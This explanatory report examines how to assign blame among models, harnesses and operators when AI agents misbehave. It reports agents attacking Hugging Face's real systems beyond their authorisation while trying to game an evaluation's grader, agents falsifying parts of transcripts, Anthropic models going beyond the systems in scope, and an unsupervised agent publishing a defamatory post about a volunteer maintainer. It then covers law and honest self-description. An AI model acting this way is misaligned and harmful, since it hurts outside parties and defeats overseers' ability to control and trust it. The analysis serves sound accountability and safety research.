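Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. "Harness" here seems to have its older meaning, the equipment around the test. Anthropic's description is fair for the opening of each run, but it fits the later part of the Opus 4.7 runs less well, because by then the model's reasoning contradicted the false statement in the prompt. Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it took its surroundings to be.

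The table doesn't show that newer models are safer, because each model was tested in a different scenario and the newest one stopped in its only run. Anthropic says that this wasn't a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests. It also thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly said which systems were in scope. That is plausible, and could be checked by running all three models through all three scenarios in a sealed copy, with both the false prompt and an accurate one.

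### Recorded reasoning in the Hugging Face attack

False beliefs explain much less of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's real systems.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the text of the models' reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. In the transcripts, agents often describe the attack on Hugging Face as outside the task. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the small sample it checked for this, METR found no agent that concluded hacking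 Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

The reasoning therefore rules out the main explanation for Anthropic's incidents. It also makes the written instructions an unlikely cause, since they restricted agents to using one specified weakness in the target.

The set-up still contributed a great deal. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the required way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. These agents had already found a way to work out the right answers, but they had concluded from a paper about the test that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about this program. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents' mistaken belief in it helped cause the attack.

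Other agents' messages also had an influence. Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. In its reasoning, one agent justified joining with "task impossible, peers doing it". But these agents had already found the board, and most had been discussing how to cheat for hours, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about the tens of thousands of agents launched. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but we can't tell which model was more prone to join without knowing how many agents running on each had the chance.

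A minority of agents behaved differently in the same circumstances. One declined to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another blocked a plan to email a stranger for access because it would be social engineering (tricking people into helping). So neither the board nor the impossible tasks made joining inevitable, but such restraint was rare. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human in their reasoning, and none of them alerted one.

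This evidence should be treated with caution. A model's stated reason for an action is itself output, and may not be what produced the action. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases METR found were small and obvious. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, which is a concern because agents running that model had joined the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

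OpenAI shut down and restricted the internal research model after the incident, so METR could not run it to test whether the agents would still have attacked if their tasks had been solvable or if they had had no message board. METR's investigation also didn't cover training. A researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took up requests on the board so readily. METR wants future investigations to examine such questions, including whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning rewarded the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

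### The matplotlib agent and its instruction file

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request with a small improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) reported that week.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, a harness that can work unattended for long periods. Its operator later came forward anonymously and published the file describing the agent's personality. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the file along with Shambaugh's analysis. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it is right. It contains no instruction to attack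 anyone. Its only firm rule is against being obnoxious or leaking private information, and beyond that "everything else is fair game".

The operator admitted supervising the agent very little. They had told it to check for replies on a schedule and to blog often about its work. When it reported a comment, they usually gave answers like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and said their only response to the complaints was to tell the agent to act more professionally. They left it running for six days after the post appeared, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that they never explained why.

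If the operator's account is true, much of the responsibility lies with the set-up. The schedule brought Shambaugh's rejection to the model, and the permissions let the agent publish without approval. An approval step might have stopped the post, although an operator who answered "dont ask me" might have approved it without reading it. The personality file probably affected the tone. Still, the model responded to the rejection of a piece of code by writing about 1,100 words on one man's character, and many models might have replied politely given the same file.

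Shambaugh gives odds for what happened:

- 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without direction
- 20% that the operator ordered or approved it
- 5% that a person did it all while posing as an AI

These percentages make sense, unlike shares of blame, because at most one of the three accounts can be true. His evidence for the first includes a 59-hour stretch of activity and long posts published too close together for a person to have researched them. He admits that the operator can't be verified and that no logs exist beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub.

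Without logs, we can't tell which model wrote the post. The operator switched among models from several companies so that no single company would see everything the agent did. A researcher could still run several models with the standard OpenClaw file and then with Rathbun's version, and have someone reject their code in a closed copy of the project. This would show how much the file matters in general, but not which model was running that day.

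It's also unclear who wrote the file. OpenClaw's standard version invites the agent to edit its own personality, and the operator said they didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. A few misspelled lines look human, while others read more like a model's work. The agent may also have picked up ideas on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where it had spent time. If a model added "Don't stand down" in an earlier session, part of what looks like the operator's instruction was model output, possibly from a different model than the one that wrote the post. A dated history of changes to the file would have settled this.

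## How does crediting or blaming "the agent" mislead people about who is in control?

Most people who heard about the matplotlib post learned only that an AI agent had attacked a volunteer. That description leaves out the personality file, the model that nobody could identify, and the operator who set the schedule. The omission does little harm in casual talk, but it matters which part people mean when they use such descriptions to decide what to fix, who should pay for damage and how far to trust a system.

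### Repairing the wrong part

Suppose the shop's support agent cancels an order that the customer only wanted to change. The manager hears that "the agent decided to cancel it". She would hear the same sentence in any of these cases:

- The developer's training left the model with a tendency to treat complaints as cancellations.
- The shop's instructions tell the model to cancel an order if a problem drags on.
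- The shop lets the agent cancel orders without approval, so nobody caught a misreading that an employee would have noticed.
- A programmer wrote a rule that cancels any order still marked "under review" after 30 minutes.

If the rule is causing the cancellations, retraining the model won't stop them, just as a new model wouldn't change the $20 refunds. Retraining may also spoil behaviour that was fine before. A programmer could fix the problem in a minute by changing the 30 in the rule to a larger number.

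Saying "the agent learned" misleads people in a different way, because it suggests that the agent will keep learning the same way. Say the agent starts giving vouchers to angry customers. The developer may have released a new version of the model, the harness may have saved a note after a voucher calmed someone down, or a colleague may have edited the prompt. The manager assumes the agent picked up the habit from experience, so she opens a chat and tells it to stop. It replies, "Understood, I'll remember that." If the harness saves nothing from that chat, her correction is lost when the session ends, and the agent gives out vouchers again the next morning. She may well conclude that the agent is disobedient, when her instruction was not in the context of any later session.

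### "It's only a tool"

Someone who has been misled like this can overcorrect by calling the agent a wrapper, or a tool that does what people tell it, and looking for every cause in the prompt.

Suppose the vouchers come from the model's training, which rewarded outputs that pleased people. The model offers an unauthorised voucher in 8% of the shop's 5,000 weekly chats, or 400 times. The manager adds "never offer vouchers" to the prompt and the rate falls to 1%. (These numbers are invented.) That still leaves 50 vouchers a week, and the next rewrite of the prompt or an unfamiliar kind of complaint could raise the rate again. She would do better to add a coded limit on vouchers and to test whether another model has a weaker tendency to offer them. The limit would block the voucher itself, but the model could still write "You'll get $20 off your next order", and the shop may have to answer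 for that statement, as Air Canada had to in a case described below.

Calling an agent a tool makes sense as a claim about responsibility, since a company shouldn't be able to hand its duties to software, but it is often wrong as an explanation of what happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were given written instructions that ruled out the attack, so their prompt contained no order to carry it out.

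OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published guidelines for model behavior, calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool" for its users. The same document lists misaligned goals among the main risks, with the example of a user who types "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. An ordinary tool, such as a hammer, can't misinterpret a request like this. Elsewhere OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee. The two comparisons are compatible if "tool" describes whose purposes the assistant should serve rather than how predictably it does so.

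### Moltbook

Both mistakes appeared in the reaction to Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. It opened in late January 2026, and its agents mostly ran on OpenClaw, the harness behind the matplotlib post. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the site claimed 1.5 million agents after five days. They had made about 124,000 posts, so at least nine in ten of the claimed agents had never made one.

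The agents' posts that spread included the announcement of a religion called Crustafarianism, a complaint that "the humans are screenshotting us" and a proposal for a private language for agents. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Reporters soon found that people were responsible for some of this. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* described screenshots in which users told their agents exactly what to post. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that some people seemed to be getting onto the site and role-playing as AI.

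*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects several other findings. The security firm Wiz found that anyone could access Moltbook's database, which showed about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents per account. The news site 404 Media found that outsiders could use this access to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most-shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

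This establishes that people could write the posts and sometimes did. It doesn't tell us how often.

### Li's timing test

Li tried to measure this from the timing of posts. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent at regular intervals, and Moltbook's instruction file set the minimum at four hours. An agent left to its timer should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person who tells an agent to post can do so at any moment. The measure is the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

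```
CoV  =  standard deviation of the gaps between posts  /  average gap

gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours:     0.7 / 4  =  0.18
gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours:    4.6 / 4  =  1.16
```

The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over the site's first fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had posted five times or more, which Li required for a classification:

| CoV | How Li reads it | Share of the 9,838 agents |
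|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The agent ran on its timer | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | A person influenced the posting | 54.8% |

Li then traced each of six viral themes to the earliest post containing its keywords. None began with an agent in the top row. Posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency began with irregular posters, and the anti-human manifestos began with an agent in the unclear group. Affectionate talk about "my human" came from Moltbook itself, whose instruction file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Li left the origin of the secret language as mixed.

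The conclusion that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" is stronger than this evidence allows. An agent can post at irregular times without any human help, because the model decides at each heartbeat whether to post. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts at random half the time, its CoV will be about 0.7, which puts it in the unclear group. If it posts at each heartbeat with probability p, the CoV is √(1 − p), so the agent has to post at more than three quarters of its heartbeats to get below 0.5.

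The site's shutdown is a bigger problem. Moltbook was offline after the security breach from the evening of January 31 to the afternoon of February 3. The paper calls this 44 hours, but the times it gives are about 68 hours apart. If the calculation includes this gap, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for three days before the shutdown and seven days after it has a CoV of about 1.6 and counts as human-influenced.

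Li uses the same shutdown to validate the method. The restart cancelled every agent's login, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, as we would expect if attentive operators ran the irregular ones. Elsewhere, however, Li suggests that regular posting rose after the restart because timer-driven agents came back before their operators did. The two accounts conflict, and the second is hard to reconcile with operators having to reconnect every agent by hand.

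The finding about viral themes is also weaker than it looks. Timing data was available for only four of the six first posters. Since 15.3% of the classified agents counted as autonomous, four random agents would include no autonomous agents about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

The drop in these themes after the restart also doesn't show that humans had been prompting them. Posts about consciousness fell from 10.2% to 4.0% of the total, which the paper attributes to people no longer pushing the topic. But "my human", a phrase the paper attributes to the site's suggestions, fell further, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and both topics may simply have grown stale.

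Li acknowledges the most basic limit: nobody has a set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted for checking the method. A researcher could make such a set by running a few dozen agents on the site, prompting half of them by hand and leaving the rest alone.

### What timing can't reveal

Even a perfect timing test would identify only what triggered a post, not who controlled it. Four accounts made 32.4% of the comments in one part of the data, almost all of them on February 5. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes this to one person running a script, and some kind of coordination seems very likely. These comments were as automatic as anything on the site, but a person probably controlled them.

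Lewis (2026), however, identifies three agents in *Autoreflection* whose patterns Lewis considers too machine-like for a person to have been operating them directly. The analysis uses a larger collection of posts with timestamps finer than a second. This is good evidence that people weren't directly controlling everything on Moltbook, but we can't estimate from three case studies how common such agents were.

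An agent that no one is operating may still be following somebody's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026), another study of the site, argues that the files OpenClaw loads into the context, such as SOUL.md for personality, let an agent's creator determine what it believes and which topics it takes up. The study concludes that the agent functions "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". Moltbook also suggested, in its instruction file, that agents start discussions about "AI/agent life". An agent could therefore have posted about its inner life exactly every four hours, with no one operating it, because someone at Moltbook had proposed the subject.

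The persona description is slightly overstated, because a personality file doesn't contain the posts. The model chose the wording and, at each heartbeat, which posts to answer. As with the matplotlib agent, a model may also have written some of the file.

For a single post about consciousness, we would want to know who or what triggered it, who wrote the instructions in the model's context, and how much of the content other models would have produced from the same instructions. Neither Musk's remark nor the reply that Moltbook was fake addresses these questions.

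### Whom people blame

A person who had very little control can get the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas in Elish's version the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed it.

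One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and they mishandled the plane. Years of automated flying had given them little practice at this, but much of the public discussion treated the crash as simple pilot error.

An agent with an approval step can put an office worker in a similar position. Suppose a shop employee has to approve 300 of the agent's requests a day on top of her other work. She clicks "approve" on a cancellation that the model should never have requested, and the log records a human decision. OpenAI's *Model Spec* warns that asking for too many confirmations can train people to accept everything.

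*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on self-driving cars whose results fit Elish's account. Participants read about invented crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was driving safely until the second one intervened and caused the crash. In others, the main driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the second one failed to intervene, so both made a mistake.

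When only one driver erred, people blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine both erred, people put less of the blame on the machine. The shop employee who approves a bad request is in the second situation, so she might expect to take more than her share of the blame. But driving differs a lot from customer support, and people may judge a driver more harshly because everyone knows what a driver is supposed to do.

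People can also shift blame toward the AI. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Joo studied how people judge real incidents in which an AI did something wrong. In one experiment, participants who read a description that gave the AI a name, age, height and hobby blamed it more than participants who did not. When people had to divide the blame among the parties involved, those who saw the AI's mind as more humanlike tended to assign less to the company.

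Neither paper measured who was in control, and both relied on short written descriptions, though that is also how most people hear about agents. If a chatty personality can shift blame away from the company that chose it, the wording of an agent's messages may do so too. A shop whose agent writes "I'm so sorry, I decided to cancel your order" may be blamed less than one whose website displays "Our system cancelled your order", even if the same rule cancelled both orders.

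### How the law divides responsibility

Courts and legislators have mostly avoided the question of whether an agent "really" decided something. They assign duties to people and organisations instead.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, separates models from systems much as this report separates models from agents. According to its recitals, a general-purpose model is not an AI system on its own, but becomes part of one when someone adds components such as a user interface. The Act's definition of a system includes software that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so it applies whether or not the system learns from use.

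The Act then distinguishes the parties:

| Term in the Act | Meaning | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Develops the model and puts it on the market | The company that trained the model |
| Provider of a system | Develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name | The software firm that sells the support agent |
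| Deployer | Uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes | The shop |

(The Act also uses the word "operator", but as a collective term for all these parties and some others.)

A deployer can take on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. A shop's support agent would not normally count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants would, and a company that heavily rebuilt such an agent might become its provider without meaning to. The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but most of those for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Some of these duties require companies to inform other companies or people the system affects, but whether an injured customer is compensated depends mainly on other law.

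*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case from February 2024, was about this question. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" phrase is the tribunal's summary of where the argument led, though people often quote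 it as the airline's own claim. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces the passage in which the tribunal went on to hold that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that a customer could rely on it as much as on any other page.

Moffatt's claim succeeded on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot, not me* explains that the airline owed him a duty of care and carelessly gave him inaccurate information, and that he lost money by relying on it. He was awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars.

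The tribunal appears to have received no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The wrong answer might have come from a language model, a script or an out-of-date file, and the result would have been the same. A company defending itself in such a case therefore gains nothing by blaming the model, but it still needs to know the cause to prevent more wrong answers. The decision has limited weight, since this tribunal's rulings don't bind the courts.

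California has ruled out a similar defence by statute. Under the state's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the law, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The rule doesn't make anyone automatically liable, and a customer who sues still has to prove the case. Defendants keep their other defences, such as disputing causation or foreseeability, and can argue that others were at fault. If the support agent wrongly cancelled a thousand orders, the shop could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that the software firm had sold it a defective product, and the firm could reply that the shop had ignored its instructions.

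Logs and reruns would be useful evidence in that argument, but they wouldn't settle it. Reruns measure how often the harm disappears when one part changes, and those percentages can add up to far more than 100%, as they did for the deleted complaints. A court dividing fault among defendants has to assign shares that total 100%, and it bases them on who failed in a duty.

### How an assistant should describe itself

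Many users never see a log, and learn what an agent did from its own messages. These four sentences are common, and each can mislead:

| What the assistant writes | What may have happened | A more accurate version |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll remember that." | Nothing was saved | "I can use that for the rest of this chat, but I have no way to save it for the next one." |
| "I decided to cancel the order." | The model requested a cancellation, and the harness ran it without approval | "I sent a request to cancel order 1182 after your last message, and the shop's system carried it out. No employee reviewed it. You can reverse it until 6 p.m." |
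| "I've learned from that mistake." | The harness saved a line of text | "I've saved a note to check the order number before cancelling. Later chats here should load it, but the mistake could still happen again." |
| "I can't give you a refund." | A coded rule blocks refunds after 30 days | "The shop's system blocks refunds after 30 days. I can pass your request to an employee, who may be able to make an exception." |

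All of these versions use the word "I". Users need some way to refer to the thing they are talking to, and "I sent a request" is clear enough without a theory of the self. "I'll remember that" is also fine when a memory store exists and the save has worked. The longer wording is useful when the shorter one might lead the user to make a mistake, such as not writing down an instruction that will be gone tomorrow.

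The second rewrite gives no reason for the cancellation. The model could easily generate one, such as "because you seemed unhappy with the product", but that might not be what led to the request. It is safer to point to the message that came before and let the customer judge.

A model can write accurate statements about memory and approvals only if its context contains the facts. The harness has to include whether a memory store exists, confirm when a save succeeds, and report whether a person or a rule approved an action. Without this information, the model can only draw on what assistants in its training data usually write. An operator who gets complaints about false promises to remember should check what the harness supplies before blaming the model for dishonesty.

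OpenAI asks its models to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially where something might surprise the user, and to account for side effects. The rewritten cancellation message follows this guidance closely. The *Model Spec* also asks the assistant to check before taking a step that is hard to undo. In one example, a user asks the assistant to clean up a mailbox, and it offers to show a list before unsubscribing from anything and to archive old messages instead of deleting them. That version covers memory in less depth, but it does mention that ChatGPT cuts very long conversations and that users may not know this. So "I'll remember that" can turn out to be false within a single chat. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

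Anthropic makes similar demands in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, to admit mistakes and to do what it says it will do. By that standard, Claude shouldn't promise "I'll remember that" when nothing will be saved.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the spec as a target rather than a description of current models, so a message like "I've saved a note" still needs to be checked against the memory store.

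OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how far an operator can change what an assistant discloses about itself. In an example from OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec*, a user asks a bot called Fred whether it runs on GPT-4, which it does, but the company that built Fred wants to keep that secret. OpenAI accepts the answer "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" because the operator asked for it, though it adds that misleading people in this way may break its usage policies. Anthropic lets operators give Claude another name and keep the underlying model confidential, but Claude is not supposed to deny being Claude. If a customer asked which model cancelled her order, Claude might refuse to answer, while Fred might say it isn't sure even though its instructions identify the model.

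## Can the line between model and agent still be drawn?

A customer who asks which model cancelled her order assumes that the agent contains a model separate from the rest. Engineers have been blurring that separation for years, and some philosophers would say that the whole system learns and decides. On their view, saying that the model proposed the cancellation and the harness ran it describes the parts without identifying what made the decision, just as saying that a hand moved a pen doesn't identify who signed.

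### Habits of the harness in the weights

One engineering argument against a clear line is that some models are trained for a particular agent. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes GPT-5-Codex as a version of GPT-5 "further optimized for agentic coding in Codex". In February 2026, Willison quoted an OpenAI insider who wrote that Codex models learn "in the presence of the harness", and that OpenAI in turn shapes the harness around how the model plans and recovers from failure.

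Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, measured what such training can do. They took one small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, and trained a separate copy of it in each of four coding harnesses. Their software sits between the harness and the model and records every context and output, while the harness runs as usual. Tests then score each repair, and reinforcement learning makes the outputs from successful attempts more likely. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified, with each trained copy running in its own harness:

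| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

The "before" column suggests that the model gained more in Codex than in Qwen Code because it could hardly operate Codex at first, not because training in Codex is much more effective. The same weights solved about a third of the tasks in Qwen Code and Pi before training, so the model could already repair code. Xu and colleagues also attribute the jump to Codex's unfamiliar tools and procedures. Even after training, the copy in Codex scored lower than the untrained model had in any of the other three harnesses. The gain of 0.6 points in Qwen Code is three tasks out of 500 and may be chance.

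We can't tell from the experiment whether the Codex copy got better at repairing code or only at using Codex, because each copy ran only in the harness it had trained in. Running all four copies in all four harnesses would answer this. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) studies the same distinction by examining when training data collected through one harness improves performance in another.

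There is better evidence that a model's weights can retain habits learned in a particular harness. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained small models on simulated household chores and then changed the format of the tool calls. During training, a model moved with `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. In the test, the same move required `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`, and the new prompt described this tool. A 7B model trained under a minimal harness succeeded in 2.7% of the tests, compared with 13.5% for the same model without this training. In a similar run with another training method, 81% of the calls were invalid, and many used names like `GoTo`, which existed in neither version.

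The timing of the harness mattered too. In the largest cases, models trained with a more informative harness beat models given the same harness only after training by 20.7 and 22.5 points. These harnesses were unusually helpful because they included the simulator's list of currently possible moves. The experiments used models with 3B and 7B parameters, mostly in one simulated environment, and larger models may cope better with a renamed tool.

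### How tightly training ties the two together

Several developers treat this dependence as a fault to remove. In *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model may depend on one format for tool calls, one way of arranging the history, or cues from the harness for when to reflect and when to stop. The remedy is to train the model in many harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) instead uses small, purpose-built harnesses, because the parts of a commercial harness are hard to vary one at a time.

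The remedy has had mixed results. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on attempts from four harnesses. This raised its average score in those harnesses by less than a point, and its scores in the best and worst of them still differed by 7.13 points. In a fifth harness, left out of training, its score did not measurably improve. Changing the harness also had a much larger effect than training on how often the model searched, edited and ran tests. But the model solved only about 2% to 9% of the tasks on average, depending on the harness, so these results are a poor guide to what training does for a strong model. *Harness-S* (2026) reports gains that carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw without further training, though scores there remained lower than in the original harness.

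Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models running in their own developers' harnesses. Such an advantage would be expected if training had fused the two. GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex, which scored 2.2 to 4.8 points below the best alternative on three benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of them, but OpenHands was ahead by 7.9 points on the third. These results count only one run per task, and OpenAI may have fitted Astra less closely to Codex than it fits its Codex-branded models. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic could gain an advantage by tuning Claude and Claude Code together, but say their data can't show it.

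Polar also counts against the blurring argument, because to train a model inside a harness, the engineers had to separate the two token by token. The record of a run is one long string in which text from the harness alternates with text from the model. Before training, the software marks each token with a 1 if the model produced it and a 0 if it came from anywhere else, and training reinforces or discourages only the tokens marked 1. The weights still adapt to Codex, because outputs that work in Codex earn rewards.

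### Techniques that moved inside

Models now learn in training some of what harnesses once supplied. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding "Let's think step by step" to a model's prompt raised its accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A 2022 diagram of an agent would therefore need redrawing by 2025 to move step-by-step reasoning from the prompt to the weights.

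The line between model and agent moved in this case but did not disappear. In 2022, deleting the sentence from the prompt removed most of the benefit. o1 reasons without such a sentence, so a user can't remove the reasoning by deleting one.

The same job can also fall to the model in one current agent and to the harness in another. Li and colleagues report that under PI, which sets no time limit on commands, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own limit into 56% to 67% of its command-line calls. In the GIMP task, Kimi K3 set no limit, so under openJiuwen the limit came from the harness. Time limits therefore don't always belong to the harness, though we can look up where the limit came from in any one run.

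Hidden reasoning is harder to examine. It may stay on the provider's servers between calls, or pass through the operator's harness as an encrypted block that only the provider can open. It is stored state by the earlier definitions, but the operator can't read or edit it. If she switches to another company's model, she also loses the old reasoning, so her test changes both the model and the stored state. She can still discard all the reasoning and compare the results, much as ARC Prize did with Astra. Only the provider can investigate finer questions, such as whether one false claim in the reasoning caused the cancellation.

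### When the harness is a document

The controller logic described so far was mostly code, but *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* moves much of it into ordinary prose. A document of a few pages sets out the stages of a job, when to call a checker, when to retry and what evidence must exist before the run ends. A model reads the document and carries it out, launching other agents to do the actual work. For one coding harness, this replaced about 60,000 tokens of code and related material with 2,900 tokens of text, and the score rose from 67% to 73%. On desktop tasks, the code version scored 47.1% and the text version 46.3%.

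Suppose the shop's document says "have a second agent check any refund over $500". The rule is the operator's, but the check happens only if a model identifies a refund as over $500 and calls the second agent. Like a refund rule in the system prompt, this one only makes some outputs more likely, so it is unclear whether a missed check is a failure of the harness or of the model. The shop could compare how often the check happens with two different models, and how often it happens with the original sentence and a clearer one. A large difference in the first comparison would point to how the models follow instructions and in the second to the wording, but the shop could find a large difference in both.

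The paper still uses code rather than prose for tool execution, parsing and sandboxing, and it advises anyone building a real product to keep safety and permissions in code as well.

### The systems reply

The philosophical case begins with a thought experiment that John Searle designed to make a different point, that running a program isn't enough for understanding. His *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) describes a man who reads no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the shapes and copy out others in reply. His answers read like a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese.

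According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a whole system that does, made up of the man, the rulebook and the paper he works on.

In an agent, the rulebook corresponds most closely to the weights, the man to the chip that does the arithmetic, and his scrap paper to the context. The harness would be whoever carries slips through the door and keeps the filing cabinet. The reply attributes understanding to whatever arrangement produces the answers, so by that standard the model has no special claim to it. For example, a model gets the test command wrong unless it reads the note "run tests with --db=local". Running the tests takes both the model and the note, so on this view the agent knows the command.

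Searle answered by having the man memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The man is then the entire system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say he might be hosting a second system that does understand, much as one computer can simulate another. Philosophers still disagree about this.

We can tell the parts of an agent apart without settling whether the systems reply is right. If it is right, the agent can know the command even though the command isn't in the weights. But that doesn't show that the model knows it too. If a second shop installs the same model without the note, the tests will fail.

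### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers make the more specific claim that a notebook can hold some of a person's beliefs. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To get to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, Otto looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he already believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up.

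They don't count every notebook. Their paper lists four features of Otto's case, and we can check an agent's memory store against each:

| Feature of Otto's notebook | Does a memory store have it? |
|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant | Yes, if the harness loads the notes into every session. A store that the model has to search often fails here |
| The information is directly available | Yes for the lines the harness loads at the start. The rest takes a tool call |
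| He automatically accepts what he reads there | It depends on the model. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 usually followed the skills it had loaded and Qwen3-32B usually didn't |
| He consciously accepted it in the past, and it is there for that reason | Nobody can show the "consciously" part. Without that word, notes from the model's own earlier output pass, and notes that a colleague or an attacker added do not |

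Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary. A short file comes close to meeting the other three if it loads every time and the model reliably acts on it.

The argument favours the agent over the model as the thing that remembers, if anything does. Otto has one notebook, but the weights behind the shop's agent also serve thousands of other businesses, each with its own notes, and some of those notes contradict each other. If all those notes extended the model's mind, the model would believe both that refunds close after 30 days and that they close after 60. It makes more sense to say that the shop's notes belong to the shop's agent.

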